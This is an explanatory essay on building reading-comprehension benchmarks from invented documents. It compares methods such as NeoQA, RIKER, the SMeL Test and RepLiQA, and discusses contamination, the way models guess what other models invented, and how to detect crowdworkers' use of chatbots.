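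Annotators took this material from private or public sources, or wrote it themselves, and removed sensitive details. They then wrote tasks and rubrics much as the CL-bench experts did. The paper only outlines the process, citing policy restrictions. It does not give the share of material from each source, so outsiders cannot judge how much of it might have been in a model's training data.

One task supplies four months of a woman's bank statements and asks which recurring expense most damages her savings. The answer is convenience stores, which an annotator would have hidden by blacking out the shops' names to protect her privacy. Messy details in real documents also complicate marking. Some of the cash withdrawals took place inside convenience stores, and a careful reader could reasonably count them or leave them out, so the rubrics give correct totals for both methods. An author inventing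 a neat set of accounts would probably never have thought of this problem.

### A clinic notice, worked through

The following notice is invented. It is much shorter than the documents in these benchmarks, but it raises most of the same choices.

> Ostlewick Lane Clinic: travel vaccinations
>
> From Tuesday 9 March, Nurse Hester Quillock will run the travel clinic in place of Dr Bram Tolliver, who is moving to our Wexmoor branch. Appointments are on Tuesdays and Saturdays. We give yellow fever vaccinations on Saturdays only.
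>
> Please hand in a list of your medicines at least 19 days before you travel, because some medicines affect which vaccines are safe for you. Put the list in the grey box by the pharmacy hatch.
>
> If you cannot come to an appointment, phone us by 7.40 a.m. on the day. After that we charge £13.
>
> Until 23 April, please use the Cobb Street entrance while builders replace the front steps.

The clinic, its staff and its rules are made up, but the medicine is real. Yellow fever has a vaccine, and some drugs do make some vaccines unsafe. An invented dose or side effect would again conflict with what the model learned in training, and could mislead a patient if someone copied the notice elsewhere. Dates also have to match their weekdays, so the author should set the notice in a year when 9 March falls on a Tuesday, such as 2027.

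Here are four questions that an annotator might write.

| Question | Reference answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A patient phones at 7.55 a.m. to cancel that day's appointment. How much does the clinic charge? | £13 | Sound |
| Why does the clinic want a list of each patient's medicines? | Some medicines affect which vaccines are safe | Answerable from general knowledge |
| Who will run the travel clinic after Nurse Quillock takes over from Dr Tolliver? | Nurse Hester Quillock | Given away by its wording |
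| How much does a yellow fever vaccination cost? | The notice does not give a price | Unanswerable |

The question about the late call works because the model has to find the time limit, work out that the patient missed it by 15 minutes, and then find the fee. Without the notice, a model might guess that a patient who phones ahead pays nothing, or guess a rounder fee.

The question about the list of medicines concerns the one part of the notice that is true everywhere. The author should keep the explanation in the notice, since real notices include explanations, but ask about an arbitrary detail instead, such as how many days before travelling a patient must hand in the list (the answer is 19).

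The question about Nurse Quillock contains its own answer. An annotator can easily write such a question with the document open, because the name feels like background. The fix is to remove the clue and ask, "Who will run the travel clinic from 9 March?" The annotator should then read all the questions together. If another one mentions "Nurse Quillock's Saturday clinic" and the model sees both, it can again get the answer from the questions.

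The question about the price can stay as it is if the builder wants to test whether a model reports that information is missing. It suits this test because the notice mentions a sum of money that a careless reader might mistake for the price. A question about the clinic's parking would be easier to reject. The builder should mark the price question as unanswerable and check it again after every edit, since adding a sentence about free vaccinations would answer it.

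### Choosing names, numbers and plots

The basic procedure for names is to generate them first and then search for real matches. The author of the clinic notice should search for "Ostlewick Lane Clinic" and for "Hester Quillock" together with "nurse", and try nearby spellings. A name does not have to be unique. A model may associate no particular fact with a common name shared by thousands of people, whereas a rare name can point to a single person. The combination of name and role matters most, because a match could weaken the test and make an invented disciplinary report appear to describe a real nurse.

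An invented name can also reveal too much about the original. Gu and colleagues give the example of renaming Tokyo as Torioka, which still sounds Japanese. A name that reveals nothing can also cause errors, such as a river becoming a "pavilion" or a school becoming somebody's birthplace. They therefore tell a language model what type of thing it is naming and give it the new names of anything related. When Vancouver becomes Metronis, the explorer George Vancouver becomes Altheon Metronis, which preserves the link between the city and the man.

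If a language model suggests the names, the author should check for ones it overuses. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that current models given little direction reuse a narrow range of names, places and occupations, and repeatedly produce a lighthouse keeper called Elias. If a benchmark were full of people called Elias, any test that supplies several documents at once would be confusing, and a model might guess the name without reading. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of 44,782 model-written stories, uses settings that a benchmark builder could borrow, including a list of 20 banned names and a threshold of three uses per name.

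Numbers should be arbitrary, not round or typical. A model might guess that a clinic charges a £10 fee or sets a 14-day deadline. People asked for a random number tend to have favourites, so it is safer to set a range and let a program draw from it. If the deadline could be any whole number of days from 8 to 27, a guesser has one chance in 20. The range should be plausible, because a £4,000 charge for a missed appointment would look like a mistake.

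Copying a real number is worse than choosing a typical one, because it can identify the real subject. Gu and colleagues point out that an invented mountain 8,848 metres high is obviously Everest. They left out measurements and population figures for this reason and because changing them can break ordinary reasoning about the world. Dates are easier to disguise. Gu and colleagues moved every date in a set of documents by the same amount, which preserved the order of events and the intervals between them, so parents were still born before their children. An author who changes amounts of money has to recalculate every total that depends on them.

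Plots need the same treatment because a model can predict how most stories end, just as it could predict many of the scientific results that Li and colleagues tested. In an invented news report, residents who protest against a library closure will probably save the library, and a whistleblower will probably turn out to be right. The author should avoid the expected outcome, or at least ask about a detail that does not follow from it, such as which councillor changed sides and what she received in return.

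Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What to Ask Next?*, included a version of this rule in their instructions. Their benchmark uses "turtle soup" puzzles, in which a player hears a strange situation and asks yes-or-no questions until the full story comes out. They took 300 puzzles from online communities, favouring popular ones, and had five puzzle designers write 100 new ones to reduce contamination. Each new story needed a clever, non-obvious solution that fully explained the opening situation. Reference documents need explanations too. If the library closes despite the protests and the report gives no reason, a human checker may take the outcome for an error. Stories also shouldn't all end in a surprise, because a model could then do well by rejecting the obvious answer. Drawing each ending at random from several plausible ones avoids making the endings always obvious or always surprising.

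### Do invented documents resemble real ones?

A critic can object that people ask chatbots about real contracts and real illnesses, not the laws of imaginary countries, and that a good answer often combines the document with background knowledge. On this view, a test that makes background knowledge useless measures the ability to answer from the document alone, which models seldom need.

The objection is weaker for documents like the one in the clinic example. Most of the staff, products and deadlines in a firm's internal manual are new to a model, so in that respect the manual is more like an invented notice than a Wikipedia article. General knowledge is still useful for reading both, provided that whoever wrote the notice kept ordinary facts about the world true.

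It is less clear whether invented names make reading harder or easier. Gu and colleagues found that models given the necessary documents along with some irrelevant ones did as well or better with invented names, and they attribute this to the absence of distracting memories. Models that had to retrieve the documents first did better with real names. *MemoReason* (2026) also builds factual and fictitious versions from the same templates but reports lower performance on the fictitious ones. The two studies use different tasks, so the effect probably depends on what the model has to do with the text. *MemoReason* also criticises comparisons between an invented dataset and an unrelated factual one, including RepLiQA's, because the two may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to memory.

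There is also some evidence that models can improve more on fictional documents than on real ones. The AllSpark Team trained a small model on altered public documents and tested it on CL-bench. Its success rate rose from 17.5% to 31.1% on tasks with fictional documents, but only from 9.0% to 12.2% on tasks with public ones. The tasks were not matched, so the public ones may have been harder. Still, a developer who saw only the fictional results would have overestimated the model's improvement on real documents.

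The objection still applies, but more to how a document is written than to its facts. An author who writes a document in order to ask questions about it tends to include little beyond what the questions need. Real notices have outdated paragraphs, vague headings and two names for the same form. The author can imitate this by starting from a real document's layout and inventing the contents, and by keeping passages that no question uses. To measure how much the invention affects scores, the builder can follow Gu and colleagues and prepare some of the documents in two versions that differ only in names and dates.

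## Having a language model write the documents

Once a builder has decided what to invent, a language model can write the documents. It works much faster than a team of paid writers, and the builder can make it list its facts before it writes any prose, so the answers are fixed before the questions are written. The main danger is that other models may be able to guess the facts it invented.

The best-documented example is NeoQA, which Glockner and colleagues built from invented news after showing how a benchmark ages when it uses real news. GPT-4o wrote all of it: 15 timelines of ten events each, 1,800 news articles about those events, and the questions, 7,348 of which passed the filters.

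### From a one-line plot to a news archive

Each timeline starts from a seed summary, a single sentence that describes an event without naming anyone. To vary the events, Glockner and colleagues had the model list 20 news genres, such as crime and food, then 20 types of event for each genre and ten summaries for each type. They drew 15 at random from the resulting 4,000 summaries. One of the 15 described a pop-up restaurant selling fusion desserts.

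GPT-4o expands the summary into an outline of ten sentences, each stating one fact. It then adds up to two more specific sentences to each, which brings the outline to 20 to 30 numbered facts. It does this at a high temperature, which makes its word choice more random. Afterwards it rereads the outline at temperature zero and corrects anything that contradicts earlier events.

A program then searches Wikipedia for every new name in the outline, and GPT-4o must replace any name that matches until the search finds nothing. The restaurant became Amber Glaze Delights, in the city of Alveris, and one of its first reviewers is a food blogger called Selvia Renek. GPT-4o also keeps a record for each person, place and organisation and updates it after every event. Renek's record includes her date of birth, height, hair colour and a dated list of everything she has done in the story. Later prompts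 include these records, which should keep details such as her profession consistent.

Even with new names, GPT-4o could retell a real scandal, so it writes several summaries of what might happen next, and a program picks one at random. GPT-4o then rewrites that summary as three mutually exclusive versions, and the program again picks one at random. In one continuation that the program did not pick, the restaurant suspended its operations for an internal audit. In the published timeline, Renek's accusations about its suppliers lead to a boycott and eventually to an ethical certification programme for local food businesses. The random picks make the story harder to predict, but GPT-4o still wrote every option, so they can't add a plot turn that it would not generate.

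GPT-4o writes the articles as four imaginary news outlets: one progressive, one conservative, one objective and one sensational. As each outlet, it chooses three sets of facts from an event's outline and writes an article about each set, so every event gets 12 articles, averaging 356 tokens each. In two further passes, it deletes claims that the chosen facts don't support and adds any chosen facts that the draft left out.

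GPT-4o writes the questions from the numbered facts, not from the articles. It picks two facts, writes a question that requires both, and adds the correct answer and five wrong ones. Every question also has a seventh option, which says the question is unanswerable. The table shows the four question types with shortened examples. The articles don't answer questions of the last two types, which are variations on multi-hop questions (questions that combine facts from two places). The final column gives the results of a human check on a sample.

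| Type | Example | Questions | Human majority agreed with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-span | How many days after its announcement did the public forum take place? | 678 | 98% |
| Multi-hop | What did the author of the #SourcingScandal article question about the certification programme? | 839 | 100% |
| False premise | What did that author question about the programme's cost? | 2,879 | 93% |
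| Uncertain specificity | What did that author question about the programme's ability to address exploitative labour practices? | 2,952 | 87% |

To answer the multi-hop example, a model has to learn from one article that Renek wrote the #SourcingScandal piece and from another that she doubted that the programme was robust enough to fix systemic problems. She did not question its cost, and no article links her doubts to exploitative labour.

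### Checking a model's work

GPT-4o wrote 2,639 time-span and multi-hop questions, and the filters removed 1,122 of them (42.5%). GPT-4o could not answer 926 of these when it saw only the facts it had selected for them. It usually judged the facts insufficient, which suggests that it had relied on something else in the story when it wrote the question. The other 196 were time-span questions that revealed part of the evidence. One included the assumptions that a data-collection period began on 1 March 2027 and that some field tests would start on 1 October, which left little to look up.

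A filter like this is strict but not independent, since GPT-4o could repeat a misreading from the writing stage when checking. Glockner and colleagues used a separate model to compare the articles with the outlines. It confirmed that facts meant to be included were present in 98.1% of cases, and that facts meant to be left out were absent in 92.2%. For most of the remaining 7.8%, it gave no clear verdict.

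Paid crowdworkers also checked 350 NeoQA items, with three people judging each. The majority agreed with NeoQA's label 94% of the time, but individuals disagreed with one another fairly often. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among several raters, corrected for chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.516 overall and only 0.39 for both false-premise and uncertain-specificity questions.

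The 94% probably makes the benchmark look better than it is, because the crowdworkers had an easier task than the models. They chose between fewer options and read a model-written justification for each. For the false-premise and uncertain-specificity questions, they saw the two relevant sentences instead of whole articles. The majority still rejected about one in eight of the uncertain-specificity labels. Whether a question goes slightly beyond the evidence is often a matter of judgement, so a model marked wrong on these questions may sometimes have given a defensible answer.

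### The same question with less evidence

Every question and article in NeoQA is labelled with the ID numbers of the facts it uses, so a program can work out which articles are needed to answer a question and supply all, some or none of them. In a benchmark of real news, someone would have to reread the whole collection to be sure that no other article contained the answer.

In the Renek example, the program can remove every article that connects her with #SourcingScandal and leave the ones about her doubts. A careful reader would then see that a blogger called Renek questioned the programme but could not know that she was the author in question, so the right response is "unanswerable". The program can instead remove the articles about her doubts, or remove both sets. In the main experiment, this procedure and the two unanswerable question types produced 1,157 answerable items and 4,802 unanswerable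 ones, each with up to 120 articles.

The models did worst when the connecting fact was missing but the answer was still present. In 69.7% to 90.7% of their errors in this condition, depending on the model, they gave the original answer. Renek does not exist, so the models could not have remembered the connection and must have guessed that the two women were the same person. Adding irrelevant articles also lowered scores, and the first 20 caused most of the drop.

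To combine the two kinds of item in one number, Glockner and colleagues use the ADTScore (Answer Deflection Tradeoff Score), the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on answerable items, acc_a, and on unanswerable ones, acc_u:

ADTScore = 2 × acc_a × acc_u ÷ (acc_a + acc_u)

Qwen2.5 32B, the best of the seven open models in the main experiment, answered about 73.8% of the answerable items correctly and recognised about 41.5% of the unanswerable ones. Its ADTScore is therefore 2 × 73.8 × 41.5 ÷ 115.3, or 53.1; the published figure, from unrounded data, is 53.2. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a model that always chose "unanswerable" would get 80.6% of these items right but have an ADTScore of zero. Phi3 mini almost never declined to answer and scored 12.9, below the 14.3 expected from random choice among seven options.

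These are small models from 2024, and their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.4 on a sample of 499 items. It answered 88% of the multi-hop questions correctly when it had the evidence, but identified only about a quarter of those with evidence missing.

### Guessing what another model made up

NeoQA's most serious weakness is that GPT-4 Turbo could answer its multi-hop questions well above chance without seeing the articles. Glockner and colleagues tested the model this way on random samples of 250 questions, each with four options and no "unanswerable" option, so blind guessing would score 25%. It scored 24.4% on time-span questions but 53.6% on multi-hop questions, even though the people and events were invented.

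Glockner and colleagues looked through the questions the model had guessed correctly and found no obvious clues in the wording. They print three of these questions. One asks for the percentage increase in voter turnout during a pilot scheme in a remote region, with the options 15, 35, 45 and 28. The answer is 35, and it's hard to see why anyone would prefer it. Another asks which problem mentioned by a clinic administrator could be eased by a data-sharing app. This one seems guessable by ordinary reasoning, because the correct option is about delays in spotting norovirus outbreaks, while two of the others are complaints about the app itself.

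They hypothesise that the cause lies in how models write. GPT-4o samples each token according to its probability, so the details it invents tend to be ones that were likely in that context. GPT-4 Turbo comes from the same developer and may assign similar probabilities, so when it is given the question and four options, it may rate the true answer as the most likely. The number of days between two events comes from subtracting one date from another, and neither model would probably rate 23 days as much more likely than 19. The filters may also have helped a little, since only the time-span questions went through the filter that removed questions answerable from incomplete evidence.

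Glockner and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an earlier experiment shows that the effect is not limited to NeoQA or to OpenAI's models. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects, from physics to religion. For each subject, every model wrote 20 questions directly and another 20 by first writing a textbook paragraph about an invented concept, then asking something that the paragraph answered. All 13 models then tried to answer the resulting 8,840 questions without the paragraphs and with the four options shuffled.

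The answers to these questions were made up by whoever wrote them, yet the models chose the intended option 54% of the time on the direct questions and 86% on the questions based on a paragraph. These figures leave out refusals, which were common on the direct questions for a few models and rare on the others. The paragraph-based procedure is much like the obvious way to build a reading test with a language model, which is to have it write a document and then a question about it. A test built this way could have a closed-book score of 86% without any contamination.

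Part of the explanation is careless question writing. For most of the models, the correct option was the longest of the four in more than half of the paragraph-based questions. But always choosing the longest option would score well below 86%, and three AI researchers who tried to guess the answers to 340 of the questions did much worse than the models. Zhou and colleagues also tested something close to the token-probability explanation by having four open models choose the option that was most predictable as a reply to the question. This method picked the intended answer for about a third of the direct questions and roughly half of the others, so word probability alone does not explain the models' success. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models also use the way the options relate to one another.

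The similarity between models probably comes from their training data. Older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX did little better than chance, whereas Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did well even before they were trained as chat assistants. Models also became more predictable as they wrote, which is a problem for anyone who wants long documents. When one model wrote five questions in a row, the others could guess the last more easily than the first.

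Fiction was less predictable than textbook prose. When the models wrote short stories and asked about a detail, such as the message in an antique locket, the success rate was 58%. NeoQA's 53.6% is close, although the two experiments used different models and different ways of writing the wrong options.

Guessing also distorts comparisons between models. On the direct questions, the best guesser was usually the model that had written the question or one from the same family, so a test written by GPT-4o may favour other GPT models. Roig cites research that found this kind of bias in smaller models but not in larger ones. A builder could reduce the risk by splitting the writing among models from several developers, but that would not remove what all the families have in common.

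### Physics that nobody has studied

Sathi and Tiwari (2026), in *ORDER*, show the same contrast between answers a model can guess and answers it has to work out. They wanted to test whether small models for controlling robots could learn the private safety rules of a laboratory or factory, so they had GPT-4.1 invent a physics of coloured objects in which, for example, a "Rubescent Decay Field" governs anything red. GPT-4.1 first wrote a master list of rules, then five further layers of text, including worked scenes and paraphrases. Each new request included all the earlier layers to keep the world consistent. The resulting text is 342,069 tokens long.

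One of their tests has 500 four-option questions about the rules. Scoring gives more weight to harder categories, and random guessing scores 25%. GPT-4.1 scored 97.8% with relevant passages from the text, so the text does contain the answers. It still scored 70.4% without them, so the passages added only about 27 points. The other test describes a group of objects and asks for the order in which a robot should safely pick them up. A danger score determines the correct order, with a fixed rule for ties. The model's score is the share of object pairs it orders correctly, so a random order would average 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.441 on one set of scenes and 0.415 on another.

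Sathi and Tiwari take these below-chance results as evidence that the invented physics conflicts with what GPT-4.1 learned in training. That seems right for the ordering task, where intuitions about real objects would mislead a model. The multiple-choice result needs a different explanation. GPT-4.1 had invented the rules itself and, even with no record of doing so, could presumably guess what it would have written. Smaller models also did better than chance without the text, scoring from 34.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57.0% (Qwen3 4B). None of them could have read about this physics, so the differences must come from how well each model guesses. A builder who tested them only with the text would miss this.

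### Putting the facts in a database first

Roig's benchmark, RIKER, avoids the problem by filling templates from a database instead of using a language model to write anything. Roig chose this method partly so that no model would be tested on text that it or a similar model had written. The database also makes it possible to ask questions that would be laborious to annotate by hand. For example, a query can add up the monthly rent on every lease that a landlord held in a given month. About 40% of RIKER's questions need information from several documents, as this one does.

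Templates could easily produce unrelated documents in which the same employee has a different manager on every page. RIKER therefore draws its names from shared pools, so the sales agent who closes a lease also files the field report about it and later receives a staff evaluation. Names left over in the pools are used for questions about people who appear in no document. These questions sound plausible, but any specific answer must be made up. The results showed that finding facts and saying when they are missing are separate skills. In one experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly answered 95.1% of questions about facts in the documents but made up an answer to 17.3% of those about missing facts, compared with 96.7% and 2.1% for GLM-4.5.

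The scale is far beyond what human annotators could support. Roig tested 33 models on collections of up to 637 documents, and the experiments used more than 21 billion tokens. A program marks the replies, so the same reply always gets the same score. If a collection leaks, the builder can generate another with a new random seed. Roig generated three more collections this way and ran four models on all four. The overall scores of the two strongest models varied by 1.5 percentage points and those of the weakest by 6.1, while the broad ranking stayed the same.

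The drawback is that the documents resemble filled-in forms. Roig varies the tone, the order of sections and the standard wording, but the leases contain none of the scanning errors, inconsistent layouts or contradictions found in real files. Roig therefore claims that a system that fails on RIKER will also fail on real documents, but not that a system that passes will succeed on them. The protection against contamination also depends on how much the program varies the documents. A model trained on one leaked collection could learn where each template puts the rent, and that knowledge would still help after the names and amounts changed.

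### Fixing the fact but not the prose

A builder can also specify only the fact that a question will ask for and let a language model write the rest of the document. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) did this in *The SMeL Test* to find out whether models can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. They generated 600 fictional government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, and gave each one a numerical fact, such as an annual budget. Working from real samples, GPT-4o then wrote documents that included this fact in the styles of seven sources, from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy theories. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry gives a disability institute a budget of $11 billion, while a character in a story remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

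The question has one checkable answer, as in RIKER, but the text around it can be as varied as the model can make it. Ahdritz and Kleiman published a generator as well as a set of documents so that anyone can produce new facts and text after a leak. A generator also lets them add sources and cover subjects that real websites seldom discuss in parallel.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also checked how much realism they might have lost by using synthetic documents. They matched 413 pairs of articles on the same topics from a collection of real and fake news published mainly in 2016 and 2017. They then inserted contradictory versions of a trivial invented detail, such as the colour of someone's shirt, into each pair. Models generally did worse on these pairs than on the synthetic documents, though their relative performance was similar. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that the real articles were harder to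 tell apart because they were all written as news, whereas GPT-4o's imitations of a newspaper and an anonymous forum differ much more in style. If so, the synthetic test overstates how well models judge sources.

NeoQA has no such comparison. Glockner and colleagues checked whether its articles were accurate but not whether they read naturally, since no real report exists of an invented event. The three sample articles they print all end with the kind of general remark that current models often write. One ends with "all eyes are now on the company's response", and another with the participants leaving a meeting hopeful. The editing passes also remove much of the incidental background that a real newspaper would include.

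*Construction of a Japanese RAG Benchmark Using Synthetic Documents on Non-existent Entities* (Li, Ohagi and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model. A language model wrote the documents, but people worked with models to produce the questions and answers. In an example from the team's March 2025 slides, a drone can carry up to 30 kg of rice. The question is how many drones it would take to move 150 kg in one trip, and the answer is five. Human work makes such a benchmark slower to extend than RIKER, but a person can notice ambiguous or silly questions, which a database query can't.

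The drone question needs a figure from the document and a calculation, like the NeoQA questions that GPT-4 Turbo failed to guess. But 30 kg is a round figure, which makes it easier to guess. A language model also made up the budgets in the SMeL Test. This did little harm because that test measures which document a model relies on, but in a reading test another model might guess the figure. A builder can combine the two approaches by having a program draw the dates, amounts and outcomes at random, as in RIKER, and a language model write the documents around them. The questions should then cover only what the program drew, because other models can guess what the language model added.

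Ahdritz and Kleiman's shirt colours suggest an easier way to keep the prose natural, which is to add one invented fact to a real article. Only that fact is safe to ask about, and it has to blend in. A sentence about a politician's shirt would stand out in a report on a budget vote, so a model could find it without reading the rest.

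## Commissioning human writers: instructions, annotation and proof of authorship

The main reason to pay human writers is that a language model should find it harder to guess what a person has invented than what another model has. The builder loses this benefit if the writers have a chatbot do the work. RepLiQA is the best-documented commission of this kind. Its record describes how a vendor organised the work and shows how little anyone could establish afterwards about who wrote the text.

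### How a vendor produced RepLiQA

Monteiro and colleagues, of the software company ServiceNow, hired writers through a data-annotation company, which they call only the Vendor. The work took about three months. The vendor assigned 80 to 90 people to write documents and 40 to 50 to write questions and answers and check quality. All of them lived in India, were between 20 and 40 years old, and held a bachelor's degree or were studying for one. The vendor paid them per document.

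Each document began with one of 17 topics, such as company policies, incident reports, cybersecurity news or regional recipes. The writer picked a narrower subject within the topic and wrote about 1,000 words on it. The average writer produced roughly 200 of the 17,954 documents. A question annotator then wrote five questions from a shortened version of the document, an answer annotator answered them from the full text, and a quality checker reviewed the result. For example, one document reports a ransomware attack on Greenfield University in October 2023. One question was which incident in October 2023 drew attention to insiders' role in security breaches, and the answer is the attack.

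The researchers reviewed small samples twice during the first month and sent detailed comments. The vendor reported that its own checkers rejected 5 to 10% of samples at first and fewer later. They usually rejected samples for shallow content, inaccurate information, wrong formatting, or unclear or irrelevant questions and answers.

Some errors remained after all of this. In a run of nine consecutive documents, some questions were attached to the wrong document. The first document had six questions, the last had four, and each document in between ended with a question about the next one. Monteiro and colleagues noticed the problem only after finishing their experiments, and then moved the questions back.

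### What the vendor told each group to do

The writers had to work in Microsoft Word, write clear and correct English, and copy nothing. They also had to vary their characters and settings, avoid offensive content, and invent names that matched no real person, place or organisation. According to the vendor, they made names with random generators or by slightly altering common ones, then searched online for accidental matches.

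The vendor told writers to do thorough research and ensure factual accuracy "even in synthetic scenarios", which conflicted with the need for invented content. It reported that they consulted news sites, industry reports, academic databases and online forums, and chose subjects from current trends. A document does need some accuracy, as the clinic notice showed. But a writer who researches cybersecurity will include true statements about it, and a model can answer questions about those from memory. The instructions did not tell writers which facts to research and which to make up, and checkers who were rejecting work for inaccuracy would have pushed them towards using real facts.

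Monteiro and colleagues also wanted to use the dataset for retrieval tests, in which a system has to find the right document among thousands. The question annotators therefore had to make each question specific enough to identify its document, asking "Where was John Smith born?" rather than "Where was he born?" They were also supposed to check that no other document could answer the question, but they could not do this reliably because they had a summary of only one document on the screen and the collection held some 18,000.

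Identifying details can also give the answer away. One RepLiQA question asks what act Simon, the winner of an award for the most pogo-stick jumps in a minute, presented at an event. The answer is pogo-stick jumping. The annotator followed the rule to identify the document, but the rule should also require that the identifying details be unrelated to the answer.

The answer annotators had to use only the document, even if it contradicted what they knew. Otherwise, the reference answer might reflect the annotator's own knowledge, and a model that answered correctly from the document would lose marks. Annotators also had to copy out the paragraph that supported each answer, which lets a checker verify the answer without rereading the whole document. Monteiro and colleagues did not examine the quality of these paragraphs in depth.

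The vendor also asked for answers in complete sentences and, a few lines later, for short answers wherever a short one would do. The choice affects scores because RepLiQA's main metric is recall, which depends on how the annotator worded the reference answer. One question asks what a Dr Moreno noted about lack of sleep and mental health, and the reference answer repeats most of the question before giving any new information. A reply that only repeated the question would score about 0.4. If the annotator had written only the new information, "a higher risk of disorders such as depression and anxiety", the same reply would have scored about 0.2, by matching only the words "of" and "and".

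### Questions written from a summary

The question annotators saw only shortened versions of the documents. The vendor's software produced these by going through each document paragraph by paragraph and picking out sentences with spaCy, a language-processing library. The vendor did not save the shortened versions, but at the researchers' request it generated new ones for ten documents. These had 57% to 69% as many words as the full documents, with a mean of 65%.

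The aim was to get unanswerable questions without asking anyone to write them on purpose. If an annotator has read the whole document, a deliberately unanswerable question is likely to sound contrived. With a third of the text missing, the annotator can ask a natural question without knowing whether the document answers it. Suppose a summary of the clinic notice keeps the sentence about phoning by 7.40 a.m. but drops the one about the £13 charge. The annotator might ask what happens to a patient who phones later and why Dr Tolliver is moving to Wexmoor. The full notice answers only the first question, but the annotator can't tell that from the summary.

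With this method, between 20.6% and 21.0% of the questions in each part of the dataset turned out to be unanswerable, and these questions probably resemble what real users ask about a text they have not read. NeoQA's unanswerable questions came instead from a model instructed to add a false premise or an unsupported detail.

It also has drawbacks. The builder cannot set the share of unanswerable questions in advance, only adjust the summaries and see how the share changes. Dropping sentences can leave a "she" without the name it refers to, so a question may credit the wrong person with something. Because the summaries no longer exist, nobody can trace such a question back to what the annotator saw.

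The "unanswerable" label is the weakest part of the method, because it depends on an annotator failing to find an answer in 1,000 words. The vendor paid the same for marking a question unanswerable as for answering it, so annotators had no financial reason to make up an answer. But they earned more by finishing sooner, and giving up is quicker than searching. A builder who copies the method should have a second person answer every question marked unanswerable, without seeing the first annotator's verdict.

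### Templates and missing conclusions

The vendor assured Monteiro and colleagues that "no language model was used by the content writers". After delivery, the researchers noticed odd brackets in some documents and searched the whole set for text between square or angle brackets. They found square brackets in 198 documents.

| What the square brackets contained | Documents |
|---|---|
| An apparently unfilled template, such as `[Region]` or `[Your Company]` | 130 |
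| A closing note that the conclusion was left out on request or under instructions | 25 |
| An ordinary change to a quotation | 21 |
| A closing note that mentions no request, such as `[End of Article]` | 9 |
| An image link in Markdown, a plain-text formatting code | 7 |
| A note about a removed conclusion, in a document that still has one | 2 |
| Something else | 4 |

The notes about conclusions are the strongest evidence of chatbot use. Several mention a request from "the user", which is what chatbots call the person typing. A writer following an editor's brief would be unlikely to use that word, and the vendor reported no instruction to omit conclusions. Chatbots often end articles with a section headed "Conclusion", so a writer who wanted to hide a chatbot's help had a reason to ask it to leave that section out. A few similar notes appeared in angle brackets.

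The templates are more ambiguous, because people use templates too. But one placeholder reads `[Random Date After September 1, 2023]`, which sounds like a chatbot repeating part of its instructions. The Markdown links are also suspicious, because people supposedly typed these documents in Word. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about model-written text from paid workers, and calls leftover markup a relatively clear signal compared with judgements of style.

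The 130 templates and 25 notes affect less than 1% of the dataset, but that is a minimum because they reveal only writers who didn't reread what they delivered. If one generated document in ten carried a note about its conclusion, 25 notes would imply 250 generated documents, and a rate of one in a hundred would imply 2,500. The record offers no way to choose between these figures.

It is also unclear whether the writers knew of a ban on language models. Monteiro and colleagues state that the annotators had instructions not to use them, but the written instructions reproduced in the paper, which the vendor described as complete, contain no such rule. The vendor also trained people over Zoom and may have announced the ban there. The written instructions encouraged writers to use tools for grammar checking and proofreading, many of which now run on language models and offer to rewrite whole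 sentences.

Monteiro and colleagues then tried a detector, Fast-DetectGPT, on every document. It uses a language model to calculate the log-probability of the text, ℓ, and compares it with the log-probabilities of alternative words that the model would have chosen at the same points:

score = (ℓ − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the alternatives. A high score means the text consists largely of words the model would have generated, which is typical of machine writing. Monteiro and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and compared RepLiQA with 51,104 replies generated by an OpenAI model and with 20,000 web pages from 2019 or earlier. To check the questions and answers, they added them to a document and measured how much its score changed.

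They describe the results as preliminary and "insufficient to conclude" whether language models were involved. The comparison could not have shown much anyway, because neither the short chatbot replies nor the assorted web pages resemble 1,000-word articles about invented events. A difference in score might reflect the kind of text rather than its author. A better test would have compared articles written to the same brief, some by people under supervision and some by the chatbots available at the time.

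The paper also cites the low closed-book scores as a check on whether the writers used language models. The scores show that the models had not memorised the facts, but they are weak evidence of who wrote the documents, since a chatbot can also invent details, such as a Greenfield University, that other models have not memorised.

### How often paid workers use language models

Estimates of LLM use among online workers range from 1% to more than 80%. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants, to summarise scientific abstracts. They then used a classifier trained on examples of known origin to estimate the share of summaries that were machine-written. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones on Prolific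 and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small tasks, and recorded what participants copied and pasted. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes using the commercial detector Pangram 4 to check 1,500 people in a persuasion experiment.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), the largest and newest study, used workers' ChatGPT histories instead of a detector. The researchers obtained the histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched them against the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They then had a model classify the conversations that took place while a task was open.

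| Source | Task | Evidence | Estimated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Summarising abstracts, Prolific | Classifier | 33 to 35% of summaries |
| Xu and Malkin | Five-minute survey, Prolific | Copying and pasting, self-reports | 8% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | The same survey, Mechanical Turk | Copying and pasting, self-reports | 83.7% of participants |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Explaining an opinion and chatting | Pangram 4 | 6.1% of participants |
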